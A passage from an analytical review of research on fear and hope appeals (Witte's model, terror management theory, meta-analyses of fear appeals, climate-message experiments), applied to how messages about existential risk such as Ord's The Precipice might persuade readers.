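Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act on the danger or defend themselves against their fear. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. If perceived efficacy is moderate, increasing the perceived threat should therefore make a message more effective at first, then suddenly less effective.

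Radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, shows how a message can fail at the first appraisal. In 1988 American officials said 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but most people did nothing. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) attributes this to low perceived threat, because people assumed their own homes were safer than average.

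Witte also proposed subtracting perceived threat from perceived efficacy to find out which process dominates in an audience. In her example, a person answers four questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who scores 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy gets −15, which predicts fear control. If the efficacy score rises to 23, the result is +1, which predicts danger control.

The formula is crude, partly because it leaves out the first appraisal. Someone who sees no danger can get a high positive score, even though the model predicts that they will do nothing. In her studies, Witte also standardised the answers against the sample average, so roughly half of almost any audience will fall on each side of zero. Her first pilot study had 20 people on one side and 19 on the other. She described the results as preliminary.

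The model mainly claims that the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Witte wrote that much research supported this, but Shen and Dillard report that pooled analyses found no such interaction, only separate effects of threat and efficacy. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, tested the practical advice that follows from the model, using a Red Cross course on preventing chronic disease. Among 230 people in Mexico and Chile, those who also learned how to change their habits did not report significantly stronger intentions to change than those who heard only about the dangers. This is weaker evidence against Witte than it looks, because people can draw on what they already know when a message offers no remedy, and most adults have heard that they should exercise and eat vegetables.

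### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people feel anxious because they want to live but know they will die. *The proximal and distal effects of mortality salience on COVID‐19‐related health perceptions* distinguishes two kinds of defence against this anxiety. Proximal defences deal with conscious thoughts of death. People push the thoughts away, deny that they are at risk or do something to make themselves safer. Distal defences begin once the thoughts have faded to the edge of awareness. People then try to feel that they are valuable members of a world that makes sense.

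These later defences need not be related to the danger. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that people protect their self-esteem and their faith in their culture's worldview, which can help or harm their health. On this theory, a reader who has just learned about human extinction might become more attached to a religion or a nation, and might support a treaty only if it fits those commitments.

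The evidence for terror management theory is poor, despite hundreds of experiments. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), researchers at 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce one of the theory's classic findings, with or without help from the original authors. Chen and colleagues pooled more than 800 studies in 2025, but Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) argues that their analysis contains clear signs of selective reporting. Rife and colleagues (2025) tested 3,447 people in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* and confirmed an early step in the theory, that researchers can prompt thoughts of death. It is much less certain that these thoughts then make people defend their worldview.

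### What hope adds

The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that emotions come from people's judgements about what is happening to them. In his account, people hope when they fear a bad outcome, want a better one and think it possible. People who are sure of success or failure have no reason to hope. Hope in this sense usually begins with a threat, so frightening readers need not spoil a hopeful message.

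The psychologist C. R. Snyder described hope as a way of thinking about goals that combines pathways, the routes a person can see to the goal, with agency, the determination to follow them. This definition is stricter than Lazarus's. A patient who longs for a cure and thinks one may turn up has hope in Lazarus's sense, but lacks pathways unless they can see something to try.

The communication researcher Amy Chadwick applied such ideas to persuasion. She proposed that people feel hope when they judge a future outcome to be important, in line with their goals, better than the present and possible. A hope appeal should therefore present an opportunity and then recommend ways to pursue it.

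The recommended action matters because people can feel hope without a sense of efficacy. They may hope that scientists will stop the next pandemic without believing that their own actions would help. Rogers would call some of this hope wishful thinking, which makes people feel better without reducing the danger.

Robin Nabi, who studies emotion in the media, argues that the order of feelings in a message also matters. A message that moves from fear to hope should hold people's attention and leave them more willing to act than one that stays frightening. Hominski and Lin (2026), in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, cite an experiment by Peinado and Nabi in which messages that moved from negative to positive feelings raised self-efficacy and intentions and made people more inclined to discuss the subject.

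Hominski and Lin did not get the same result. They gave 440 American students one of three messages about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer: facts alone, facts followed by a threat, or facts followed by a threat and then hope. Unvaccinated students who read the hopeful ending were no more likely to intend to get vaccinated. But the three messages didn't produce significantly different emotions across the whole sample. The experiment therefore shows that a hopeful ending can fail to make people hopeful, and provides little evidence about what hope does once they feel it.

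### Models for individuals, a story about humanity

Theories of fear appeals mostly concern one person deciding whether to floss, quit smoking or get a shot. Westcott, Ronan and colleagues (2017) note in *Expanding protection motivation theory* that Rogers's theory applies where there is an effective response "that can be carried out by the individual". They extend it to people who must protect animals as well as themselves in Australian bushfires. Even then, one person can sometimes carry out the response alone, as when someone who lives with one cat puts it in a carrier and leaves.

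Rogers meant his theory to cover threats to other people and even to other species, so these theories can be applied to the kind of danger Ord describes. The difficulty is that Ord's main agent is humanity, and no individual reader can sign a nuclear treaty or make every company screen the DNA it sells.

An action against an individual health risk can be both easy and effective, but actions against existential risk tend to be one or the other. Almost anyone can talk to friends about extinction, so self-efficacy is high, but few people would expect a conversation to prevent a catastrophe, so response efficacy is low. Universal DNA screening might reduce the risk considerably, so response efficacy is higher, but almost no one can bring it about alone, so self-efficacy is close to zero. Collective efficacy can help because people who believe that many others will do their part have more reason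 to think that a small contribution counts, though they may also decide that the others can manage without them.

Witte lists reactor accidents, nuclear fallout and DNA technology among the hazards that people tend to find both frightening and beyond their control. She also classifies angry protest by people who live near a reactor as fear control, alongside denial. But protest may be the most effective thing citizens can do about a danger that only governments can reduce. A researcher who used her classification could therefore conclude that a message had failed even though it led to a successful political campaign.

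Witte's practical advice applies more easily to existential risk. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Witte concluded that officials should have told people what they could do.

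### Two messages compared

Suppose one person reads *The Precipice* and another reads this invented message: "Everyone will die. Within your lifetime, a technology that nobody can control will kill you and everyone you love. Nothing can stop it." The scores below, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), are rough judgements of what each text would lead a trusting reader to believe. Real readers might differ a good deal. *The Precipice* has two columns because its scores depend on whose action the reader has in mind.

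| Belief | *The Precipice*: humanity cuts the risk | *The Precipice*: one reader speaks up | "Everyone will die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Susceptibility | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Response efficacy | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-efficacy | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Collective efficacy | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Susceptibility is lower for *The Precipice* because Ord's one-in-six figure covers a whole century. If the risk were spread evenly, a reader with 40 years left would have about a 7% chance of living to see an existential catastrophe.

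Rogers's original formula multiplies the scores, after subtracting one from each so that the lowest possible value is zero. The doom message then gets 6 × 6 × 0 = 0, even though its threat is the greatest possible. *The Precipice* gets 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 out of a possible 216 for humanity's action, but 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 for the reader's. The higher figure is misleading, because the revised theory also requires people to be able to carry out the action themselves.

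Witte's formula gives the doom message 2 − 14 = −12, which is well into the range for fear control. *The Precipice* gets 7 − 10 = −3 in both columns. Replacing self-efficacy with collective efficacy in the first column raises its score to 11 − 10 = +1. The prediction for Ord's book therefore changes from defensiveness to action if readers count what humanity can do, a belief that Witte's model omits. Slightly different scores could also change the prediction, because the margins are so small.

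The book could instead fail at the first appraisal, as the radon campaign did, if readers think a danger spread over a century has little to do with them. Ord's cheerfulness might make them more likely to think this. Readers should react readily to the doom message, but in the wrong way.

The theories make these predictions for the two messages:

| Theory | *The Precipice* | "Everyone will die" | Result that would count against the theory |
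|---|---|---|---|
| Drive model (Janis) | Fear rises, then eases; readers accept the advice that eased it | Fear stays high; readers avoid the subject | People whose fear never eases follow the advice as often as people who feel relief |
| Parallel response (Leventhal) | Danger control is more likely, especially with a specific plan | Fear control is more likely | Almost none, unless researchers first specify when each process should win |
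| Protection motivation (Rogers) | Some motivation, if readers see an action they can take | None; fatalism or denial | People who think nothing would work are as motivated as everyone else |
| Extended parallel process (Witte) | Indifference if the risk seems remote; otherwise the result depends on efficacy | Avoidance, denial or anger at the messenger | A greater threat increases action just as much when efficacy is low as when it is high |
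| Terror management | Denial or self-protection at first; later, readers may take pride in helping to protect the future | The same at first; later, readers cling to their existing worldview | Reminders of death leave people's defences and worldviews unchanged |
| Hope appeals (Chadwick) | Hope, and more action if the steps are clear | Little hope or action | People become more hopeful but no more willing to act |
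| Fear to hope (Nabi) | Readers stay engaged and finish more willing to act | Readers disengage | The same material works as well with the hopeful part first |

The terror management row takes some interpretation. Ord's image of future schoolchildren studying this period could help readers feel part of something that will outlast them. The doom message takes that comfort away, because nobody would be left to remember them.

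Most of these theories predict that *The Precipice* would do better, so comparing the two messages directly could not show which theory is right. The messages differ in the odds they give, the remedies they offer and how hopeful they are, and any of these could explain the result. A better experiment would keep the threat the same and change one thing at a time. For example, some readers could read about a law that would reduce the danger, while others also read how many people were already campaigning for it.

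## What pooled experiments on fear appeals found

Most experiments on fear appeals are small, so each of the theories above has a few that support it and a few that contradict it. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On the whole, the meta-analyses show that frightening messages persuade people a little better than milder messages or no message. Researchers still disagree about what happens when people see no way to protect themselves, as is likely after a doom-centred message.

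### The average effect

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a message meant to frighten them, while a comparison group saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The experimenters measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whichever of these measures were available for each sample.

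The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary.

An effect of this size is modest but could matter in a large campaign. If 50 in 100 people would get a vaccination anyway, a frightening message would raise that to about 61. If only 5 would, it would raise that to about 9. These figures assume that willingness follows a bell curve and that behaviour changes as much as the overall average. The second assumption may be generous, since in Leventhal's tetanus experiment fear improved attitudes without affecting who got the shot. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message would be the more persuaded about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

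The results varied much more between samples than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular message. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for features that went with larger effects:

| Message or audience | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
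| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Recommends a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
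| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

Messages that reassured people about the remedy or their ability to use it had about twice the effect of messages that didn't. Messages promoting one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, had a similar advantage over those promoting habits, such as regular exercise. But nobody randomly assigned these features to the experiments, and vaccination differs from exercise in many ways besides frequency.

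Messages that stressed only how bad a harm would be improved attitudes and intentions, but may have had no effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk improved all three. This is a problem for writers on extinction, who can describe a very severe harm but, on Ord's figures, cannot tell readers that it will probably happen to them.

The difference between students and the general population could be due to chance, because the intervals overlap. Still, the experiments relied heavily on students, and the average age was about 23. A campaign aimed at the whole public would probably have a smaller effect than the headline figure.

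### More frightened, but not much more persuaded

Adding fear beyond a moderate level did not seem to help. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of fear with a middle one in 21 samples where the experimenters had used at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. That interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction, so the result doesn't support Janis's idea that terrifying messages work worse than moderately frightening ones, nor does it show that they work better.

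Researchers measured how frightened people were in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on persuasion.

Road safety campaigns show an even bigger gap between the fear messages arouse and their effect on behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages, which typically showed death and injury on the road, made people much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64, or roughly *d* = 1.7). Their effect on driving was close to zero and not significant (a correlation of 0.03, or about *d* = 0.06). The experiments measured driving by asking people what they intended to do, putting them in a simulator or having them react to video footage, and none observed them on real roads.

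### Does fear backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, action or audience for which fear appeals reliably did harm. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning, came closest. Their average effect was −0.11, but with only 18 samples the plausible range ran from −0.41 to 0.18. Such messages were less effective when they mentioned death, as terror management theory predicts, but the difference was not significant.

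Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had used much stricter rules and reached a less favourable conclusion. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy. The six that qualified combined strong or weak threats with reassuring or doubtful remedies. A stronger threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy had a larger effect (*d* = 0.71), but only when the threat was high.

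Witte's model predicts this interaction, which Shen and Dillard said pooled analyses had not found. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies have shown that the campaign also raises efficacy.

Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018). In it, Kok, Peters and colleagues argued that frightening people into changing their behaviour works only under "specific, rare circumstances". According to Malouff's summary in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), they argued that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour among people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. Malouff agreed that experiments are valuable but asked what else should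 count as evidence.

Moussaoui and colleagues list seven published replies to Kok and colleagues, including Malouff's. In one, White and Albarracín argued that fear appeals change behaviour in laboratory experiments. In another, Brewer, Hall and Noar defended pictorial warnings on cigarette packs. Albarracín was one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, so researchers on opposite sides of the argument produced the two large meta-analyses.

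### Why the two sides disagree

The two meta-analyses agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that threats work better when people have a remedy they believe in. They differ on whether a threat without such a remedy helps a little, has no effect or does harm. Peters and colleagues' six experiments suggest that it has no effect, so the claim that fear generally backfires goes further than either meta-analysis.

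Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. When an experiment included a group that saw no message, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the frightened group with that one. The frightened group had then received facts and advice as well as a threat, and any of these could explain why it was more persuaded. Peters and colleagues' rules make it easier to isolate the effect of the threat itself. But neither meta-analysis set out to compare fear with hope. The average of 0.29 means that more frightening messages were more persuasive than less frightening ones or no message at all, and a hopeful message might have done better or worse.

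The two teams also counted different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour because the three usually moved together, though they could check this in only 17 samples. Critics who care whether people quit smoking have good reason to want behaviour reported separately. When Tannenbaum and colleagues did that, messages that stressed both severity and personal risk still had an effect, somewhere between 0.24 and 0.63. Some of this behaviour was self-reported, such as whether people said they had sought help. About four-fifths of the samples were measured on the same day as the message, but effects looked no smaller in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later.

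The rules for including experiments may matter most. Many of the messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis didn't mention a remedy. As with the Red Cross course, readers could rely on what they already knew, so these messages don't show how fear affects someone who feels helpless. The experiments that Peters and colleagues included come closer to testing that, but there were only six, so one unusual result could change the answer.

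An experiment by Smalec and Klingle on people with bulimia shows how hard it can be to identify a backfire. When a message said that asking for help would be easy, stressing the threat had a very large positive effect (*d* = 1.40). When it said that asking would be hard, the effect was negative (*d* = −0.60). Each figure comes from just 22 people, and a rough calculation gives a range of about −1.5 to 0.3 for the second. That range includes zero, so the apparent backfire may be due to chance.

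### Which kind of reassurance helps

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy statement makes fear appeals more effective. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and found an average effect of 0.31. They started from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list, and their own search added only 15 comparisons, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier figure.

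Fear appeals seemed to work better when they told people that the recommended action works, with an average effect of 0.35 compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). This fits poorly with Rogers and Witte's view that people need both beliefs.

It is too early to conclude that self-efficacy doesn't matter. Only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of statement separately, so Bigsby and Albarracín mostly had to compare different experiments on different topics. Telling people "you can do this" may also fail to convince them. A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarize, looked at whether people's beliefs had actually changed. Interventions that raised people's sense of risk had an effect of 0.98 when they also raised both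 self-efficacy and the belief that the action would work (seven comparisons), but only 0.38 when they raised that belief without raising self-efficacy (eight comparisons).

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at fear appeals that undermined people's confidence. Those that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect (0.23), while those that called the action difficult had an effect of 0.09, which was not clearly different from zero. These messages are the closest in the collection to doom-centred messaging, but the resemblance is weak. One included a warning that people can catch HIV even when using a condom, which is discouraging but doesn't present the situation as hopeless.

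### Mixed results on vaccines

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, 35 of them on COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 38 studies that measured intention to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals significantly increased it, and four found a negligible or negative effect. In one of these four, Chinese adults who saw posters with a fear appeal were less willing to get vaccinated than those who saw posters without one.

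Eighteen significant results out of 38 are compatible with a real but fairly small benefit. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment with 85 people in each group would detect it only about half the time. Limbu and Huhmann counted significant results instead of averaging the effects, so their review can't show how large the benefit was.

Fear appeals increased intentions to vaccinate in 82% of the studies from non-Western countries and 35% of those from Western countries. The studies also differed in their vaccines, dates and messages, so culture may not be the reason for the gap.

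Some of the messages in the review are not especially frightening. Many of the experiments compared a loss frame, which describes what people risk by refusing a vaccine, with a gain frame, which describes what they gain by accepting it. Two experiments dealt directly with hope. In one, on the HPV vaccine, the loss frame made people less hopeful, and they then thought less carefully about the message and were less willing to get vaccinated. In the other, hopeful images did more than frightening ones to convince people that new COVID-19 variants were a threat to health. If that result is typical, presenting a danger hopefully need not make it seem less serious.

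### From personal health to human extinction

About 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health, and most of the rest concerned other familiar dangers. Existential risk differs from these personal dangers in several ways, some of which may make fear appeals more effective and others less. The table gives a judgement about each difference, using the pooled results where they help.

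| How existential risk differs | Likely change in a fear appeal's effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is less likely to strike a given reader | Weaker | Stressing severity without personal risk did not clearly change behaviour |
| The harm is far greater | Little change | The highest levels of fear worked no better than moderate ones |
| The danger is unfamiliar | Stronger if people find it credible, weaker if it sounds like science fiction | People have fewer settled opinions to defend |
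| Experts disagree about the odds | Weaker | Readers who dislike the message can find an expert who rejects it |
| Few of the remedies have a record of success | Weaker | Messages worked better when they said that the action works |
| Governments and companies control the main remedies | Weaker | Readers may think their own contribution makes no difference |
| Readers seldom have to give up a habit they enjoy | Stronger | They have less reason to make excuses |
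| Some requests are small and one-off, such as signing a petition | Stronger | One-off actions showed about twice the effect of repeated ones |
| Other requests take years, such as changing career | Weaker | Repeated actions showed smaller effects |

Fear appeals may have much larger effects when the threat is unfamiliar. In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included in their analysis, warnings about marijuana had slightly negative effects on students' intentions, whether or not the students used it. A warning about a drug the researchers had invented had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the analysis. Nobody had tried the invented drug or had a friend who had taken it without harm. Many people know as little about engineered pandemics, so a first warning might change their opinions more than the average from health studies suggests.

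The effect on action is probably smaller than 0.29, because most of the differences that make a fear appeal weaker concern what readers can do. Messages about the environment or society provide some evidence, since they often concern shared problems. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the average effect of these messages at 0.24, based on 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín, who left out attitudes, put it at 0.06, based on 11. An effect of 0.06 would raise 50 people in 100 to about 52. Such messages may change what people think more than what they do, although with so few samples the difference between the two estimates could have other causes.

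COVID-19 was also a danger that people could control only together. Richmond, Sharpe and Menzies (2022), in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, gave 375 people news articles that varied in how threatening they were and how much they boosted readers' confidence that they could follow the precautions. The threatening articles made the virus seem more threatening, but neither the threat nor the reassurance made people more willing to take precautions such as keeping their distance.

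Many participants may have had little room to become more willing to take precautions. In the team's first pilot study, in May 2020, people who read a reassuring article already averaged 59 out of 70 on their intentions to do so. Few people are nearly that committed to preventing human extinction, so a message about it has more room to change their intentions, provided it gives them something to do.

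## Experiments on climate messages: hope against doom

Climate change is the closest well-studied comparison for the dangers Ord writes about. It threatens everyone, much of the harm lies decades away, and governments and companies control most of the remedies. Campaigners have argued for years about whether to frighten people or encourage them, so researchers have tested both. The comparison is imperfect because most people already believe in climate change and have some idea of what could be done about it, while few have thought much about engineered pandemics.

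### A tournament in 63 countries

In the largest test, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant saw one message, or a passage from *Great Expectations* as a control. Three of the messages matter most here:

- The "doom and gloom" text described the consequences of climate change, with pictures. It warned that people who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime.
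- The letter exercise asked people to write to a child, then under five, who would read the letter as an adult in about 2055. They described what they had done and wanted to do to leave a habitable planet, and how they hoped future generations would remember them.
- The collective action text gave examples of people solving shared problems, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, and said there was still time to make a difference.

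The letter resembles Ord's hope that his generation will tell its grandchildren it "did not stand by". The collective action text is the closest of the 11 to a hope appeal.

No message changed beliefs or policy support by much. On scales from 0 to 100, the largest gain in belief was 2.3 points, from a message about disasters close to home. The largest gain in policy support was 2.6 points, from the letter. On average, the doom text did not exceed these gains, but it lowered neither belief nor policy support. Scores had little room to rise, since average belief was already about 86 and average policy support about 72.

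The results for sharing were different. The researchers asked participants who used social media whether they would post a tip about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut food-related emissions. The doom text increased willingness to share by 12%, more than any other message. The tip was encouraging and called the change "an easy way" to fight climate change, so the doom text made people more willing to share a solution.

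The effects varied with how strongly people already believed in climate change. The doom text reduced support for climate policies among people with low or moderate belief, though it made even doubters more willing to share the tip. The letter increased policy support at almost every level of belief. The collective action text made doubters more likely to believe in climate change, but it increased policy support mainly among people who already believed in it at least moderately.

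An older experiment also found that doubters can react badly to dire warnings. In *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the Association for Psychological Science says participants read news articles that began with the same facts but ended with either apocalyptic warnings or possible solutions. The apocalyptic ending made people more sceptical about global warming, while the hopeful one made them more open to believing in it, including those who believed strongly that the world is just. But the British Psychological Society has since reported on an experiment in which pessimistic endings could make people more engaged, so the ending alone doesn't determine how people respond.

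### Does gloom stop people making an effort?

The last task in the tournament tested whether people would do something tedious for the climate. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular digits, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant finished. No message led to more trees than the passage from Dickens did, and the doom text seemed to reduce the number.

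In Scientific American, members of the team suggested that one person's efforts may seem futile beside such enormous stakes. This is the helplessness that critics of doom predict. But the letter exercise also seemed to reduce tree planting, even though it asked people to describe their own efforts to protect the planet. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so some participants may just have wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the other messages appeared to increase tree planting.

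In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave a second task to some of the tournament's participants in six countries. In each of 24 rounds, people chose to spend ten seconds either resting, which earned a small donation, or rapidly clicking boxes, which earned a larger one. The donations went to a climate charity in half the rounds and to a charity that feeds the hungry in the other half. Because both options took the same time, impatience could not explain a choice to rest.

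People in the control group worked slightly harder for the food charity. The doom text removed this preference, increasing the share of rounds in which people chose to work for the climate by about 3% relative to food. But the same figure could arise if the text made people work less for the food charity rather than more for the climate. The doom text also had no clear effect on the team's other measure, which estimated how much the effort put each person off. Only two messages consistently affected both measures, one about disasters close to home and one that presented climate action as a patriotic way to protect the national way of life.

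Cutler and colleagues think their clicking task is the better measure. In their sample, 61% of people reached the maximum score in the tree task and 27% in the clicking task, so the tree task could not easily detect an increase in effort. But they excluded almost half of the eligible people who reached the clicking task, mostly for missing too many rounds, and the rest may have been unusually conscientious. The results of the two tasks give little reason to think that a single gloomy text paralyses people or reliably gets them to work harder.

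### Good news and good prospects

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether such news encourages people to do more. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also didn't make people feel more capable of making a difference, contrary to some predictions.

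They mainly compare good news with bad news, so part of the gap in motivation may come from the bad news increasing it, not from the good news reducing it. Their first study, a survey of 574 people, fits that reading, since negative emotions correlated with motivation much more strongly than hope did.

Nabi, Gustafson and Jensen (2018), in *Framing Climate Change*, got a more favourable result for hope. Some participants first read about a threat. All then read about environmental policies, described in terms of either what the policies would gain or what people would lose without them. The gain versions worked largely by making people hopeful, and more hopeful people had more favourable attitudes to the policies and were more willing to campaign for them. The results also supported Nabi's idea that the order of emotions matters. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the messages,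 so people who became hopeful may have been more inclined to campaign in the first place.

The two experiments used different kinds of good news. Hornsey and Fielding told people that something had already gone right, which can suggest that others have the problem under control. Nabi and colleagues told people what they stood to gain from a policy. Ord mostly does the second. The past progress he cites is in poverty, literacy and life expectancy, not in extinction risk, which he says has risen sharply since 1945. A message that the risk had just halved would be closer to Hornsey and Fielding's experiment.

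### Active and complacent hope

People can be hopeful about a danger because they think they can do something about it (active hope) or because they think nobody needs to (complacent hope). *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* describes a similar distinction made by the psychologist Maria Ojala. She found that "constructive" hope, which includes confidence in collective action, was associated with greener behaviour, while hope based on denying that climate change is serious was associated with less of it.

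Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that distinguished constructive hope from false hope. People with constructive hope agreed that "humanity will rise to the occasion", while people with false hope agreed that there was no need to worry because nature would take care of global warming. The survey also distinguished two kinds of doubt. People who doubted that others were willing to act tended to be more engaged, while those who thought humans couldn't affect the climate tended to be less engaged.

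Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, pooled 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included personal behaviour, campaigning, support for policies and seeking information. Hope about actions people could take, alone or with others, had a correlation of 0.40 with engagement. The correlation was 0.26 for hope about reaching a goal or solution, 0.13 for hope about climate change in general, and −0.40 for hope based on denial.

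These correlations don't show that hope makes people act. Campaigning may make people hopeful, or confidence in their own abilities may lead them both to campaign and to feel hopeful. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed after researchers controlled for people's sense of efficacy.

Experiments are a better test, and they found much smaller effects:

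| What the message or activity offered | Average effect on engagement (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society can solve the problem | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 12 |
| The reader can make a difference | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 | 2 |
| The problem is important | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.25 | 6 |
| Action will keep conditions as they are | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 | 3 |
| A combination of these | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 | 8 |
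| A training programme or simulation | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.68 | 2 |
| All | 0.08 | 0.002 to 0.17 | 33 |

An effect of 0.08 would raise a share of 50 people in 100 to about 53 in 100. The effect is close to the 0.06 that Bigsby and Albarracín found for fear appeals about the environment and society, although the two analyses used different comparison groups.

The large effect in the table is uncertain because neither the training programme nor the simulation had a control group. The researchers only compared participants' answers before and after. Something else may have changed in the meantime, or people may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted.

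Messages about keeping conditions as they are seemed to do slightly worse than messages describing the losses that inaction would bring. This may matter for how people present existential risk, because "If we act, humanity will survive" promises readers only what they already have. Ord also describes a future much better than the present. Geiger and colleagues recommend testing messages that promise real improvements, such as better health or new jobs, because the experiments they pooled did not test any.

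The messages made people more hopeful, with an average effect of 0.31. But once Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual study, the messages that increased hope most were not the ones that increased engagement most. A hopeful message may succeed because it tells people what they can do, with hope only a side effect.

Ord's hopeful passages differ in how much they depend on action. The sorting below is a judgement, and some passages could reasonably go elsewhere.

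| Passage in Ord | What the hope depends on | Kind of hope |
|---|---|---|
| People with useful skills can work on the problem | The reader's own actions | Active |
| His generation will say it "did not stand by" | The reader and others acting together | Active |
| Survival is "a choice humanity will make" | What humanity does | Active, but gives the reader no particular part |
| Humanity will succeed "because we will rise to" the challenges | What humanity does | Active, but could suggest that others will manage |
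| Humanity is like a 16-year-old | Growing up, which most teenagers do anyway | Partly complacent |
| People who predicted the end of progress have usually been wrong | A trend continuing | Complacent, unless readers notice his condition that humanity must avoid catastrophe |
| Humanity may run out of dangerous technologies to invent | A fact about the world | Complacent if it stands alone |

None of these passages denies the danger, so none expresses the kind of hope that had a correlation of −0.40. Ord's belief that humanity will rise to its challenges is almost word for word the survey's example of constructive hope. But his best-known hopeful lines are mostly about what humanity can do, and the 12 climate messages about what society can do had almost no effect. The lines that give readers a role look more promising, though only two of the pooled messages did this, both from the same experiment.

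### Fear and dread

The effects of frightening messages also depend on whether people think the worst is avoidable. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release, describes a survey of 418 people in Britain by Sarah Gradidge and colleagues. Participants rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, including fear and dread. People who felt more fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while people who felt more dread were less likely to. The release describes dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense that the outcome is inevitable. None of the ten emotions predicted belief in climate change.

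Witte's model predicts this pattern, but the survey is correlational. Participants didn't read a frightening message, and their dread may have been about something unrelated, such as a medical appointment. With ten emotions to compare, one or two may also have correlated with policy support by chance. Gradidge recommends "manageable levels of fear", but the survey can't show that a campaign would lose support by provoking dread.

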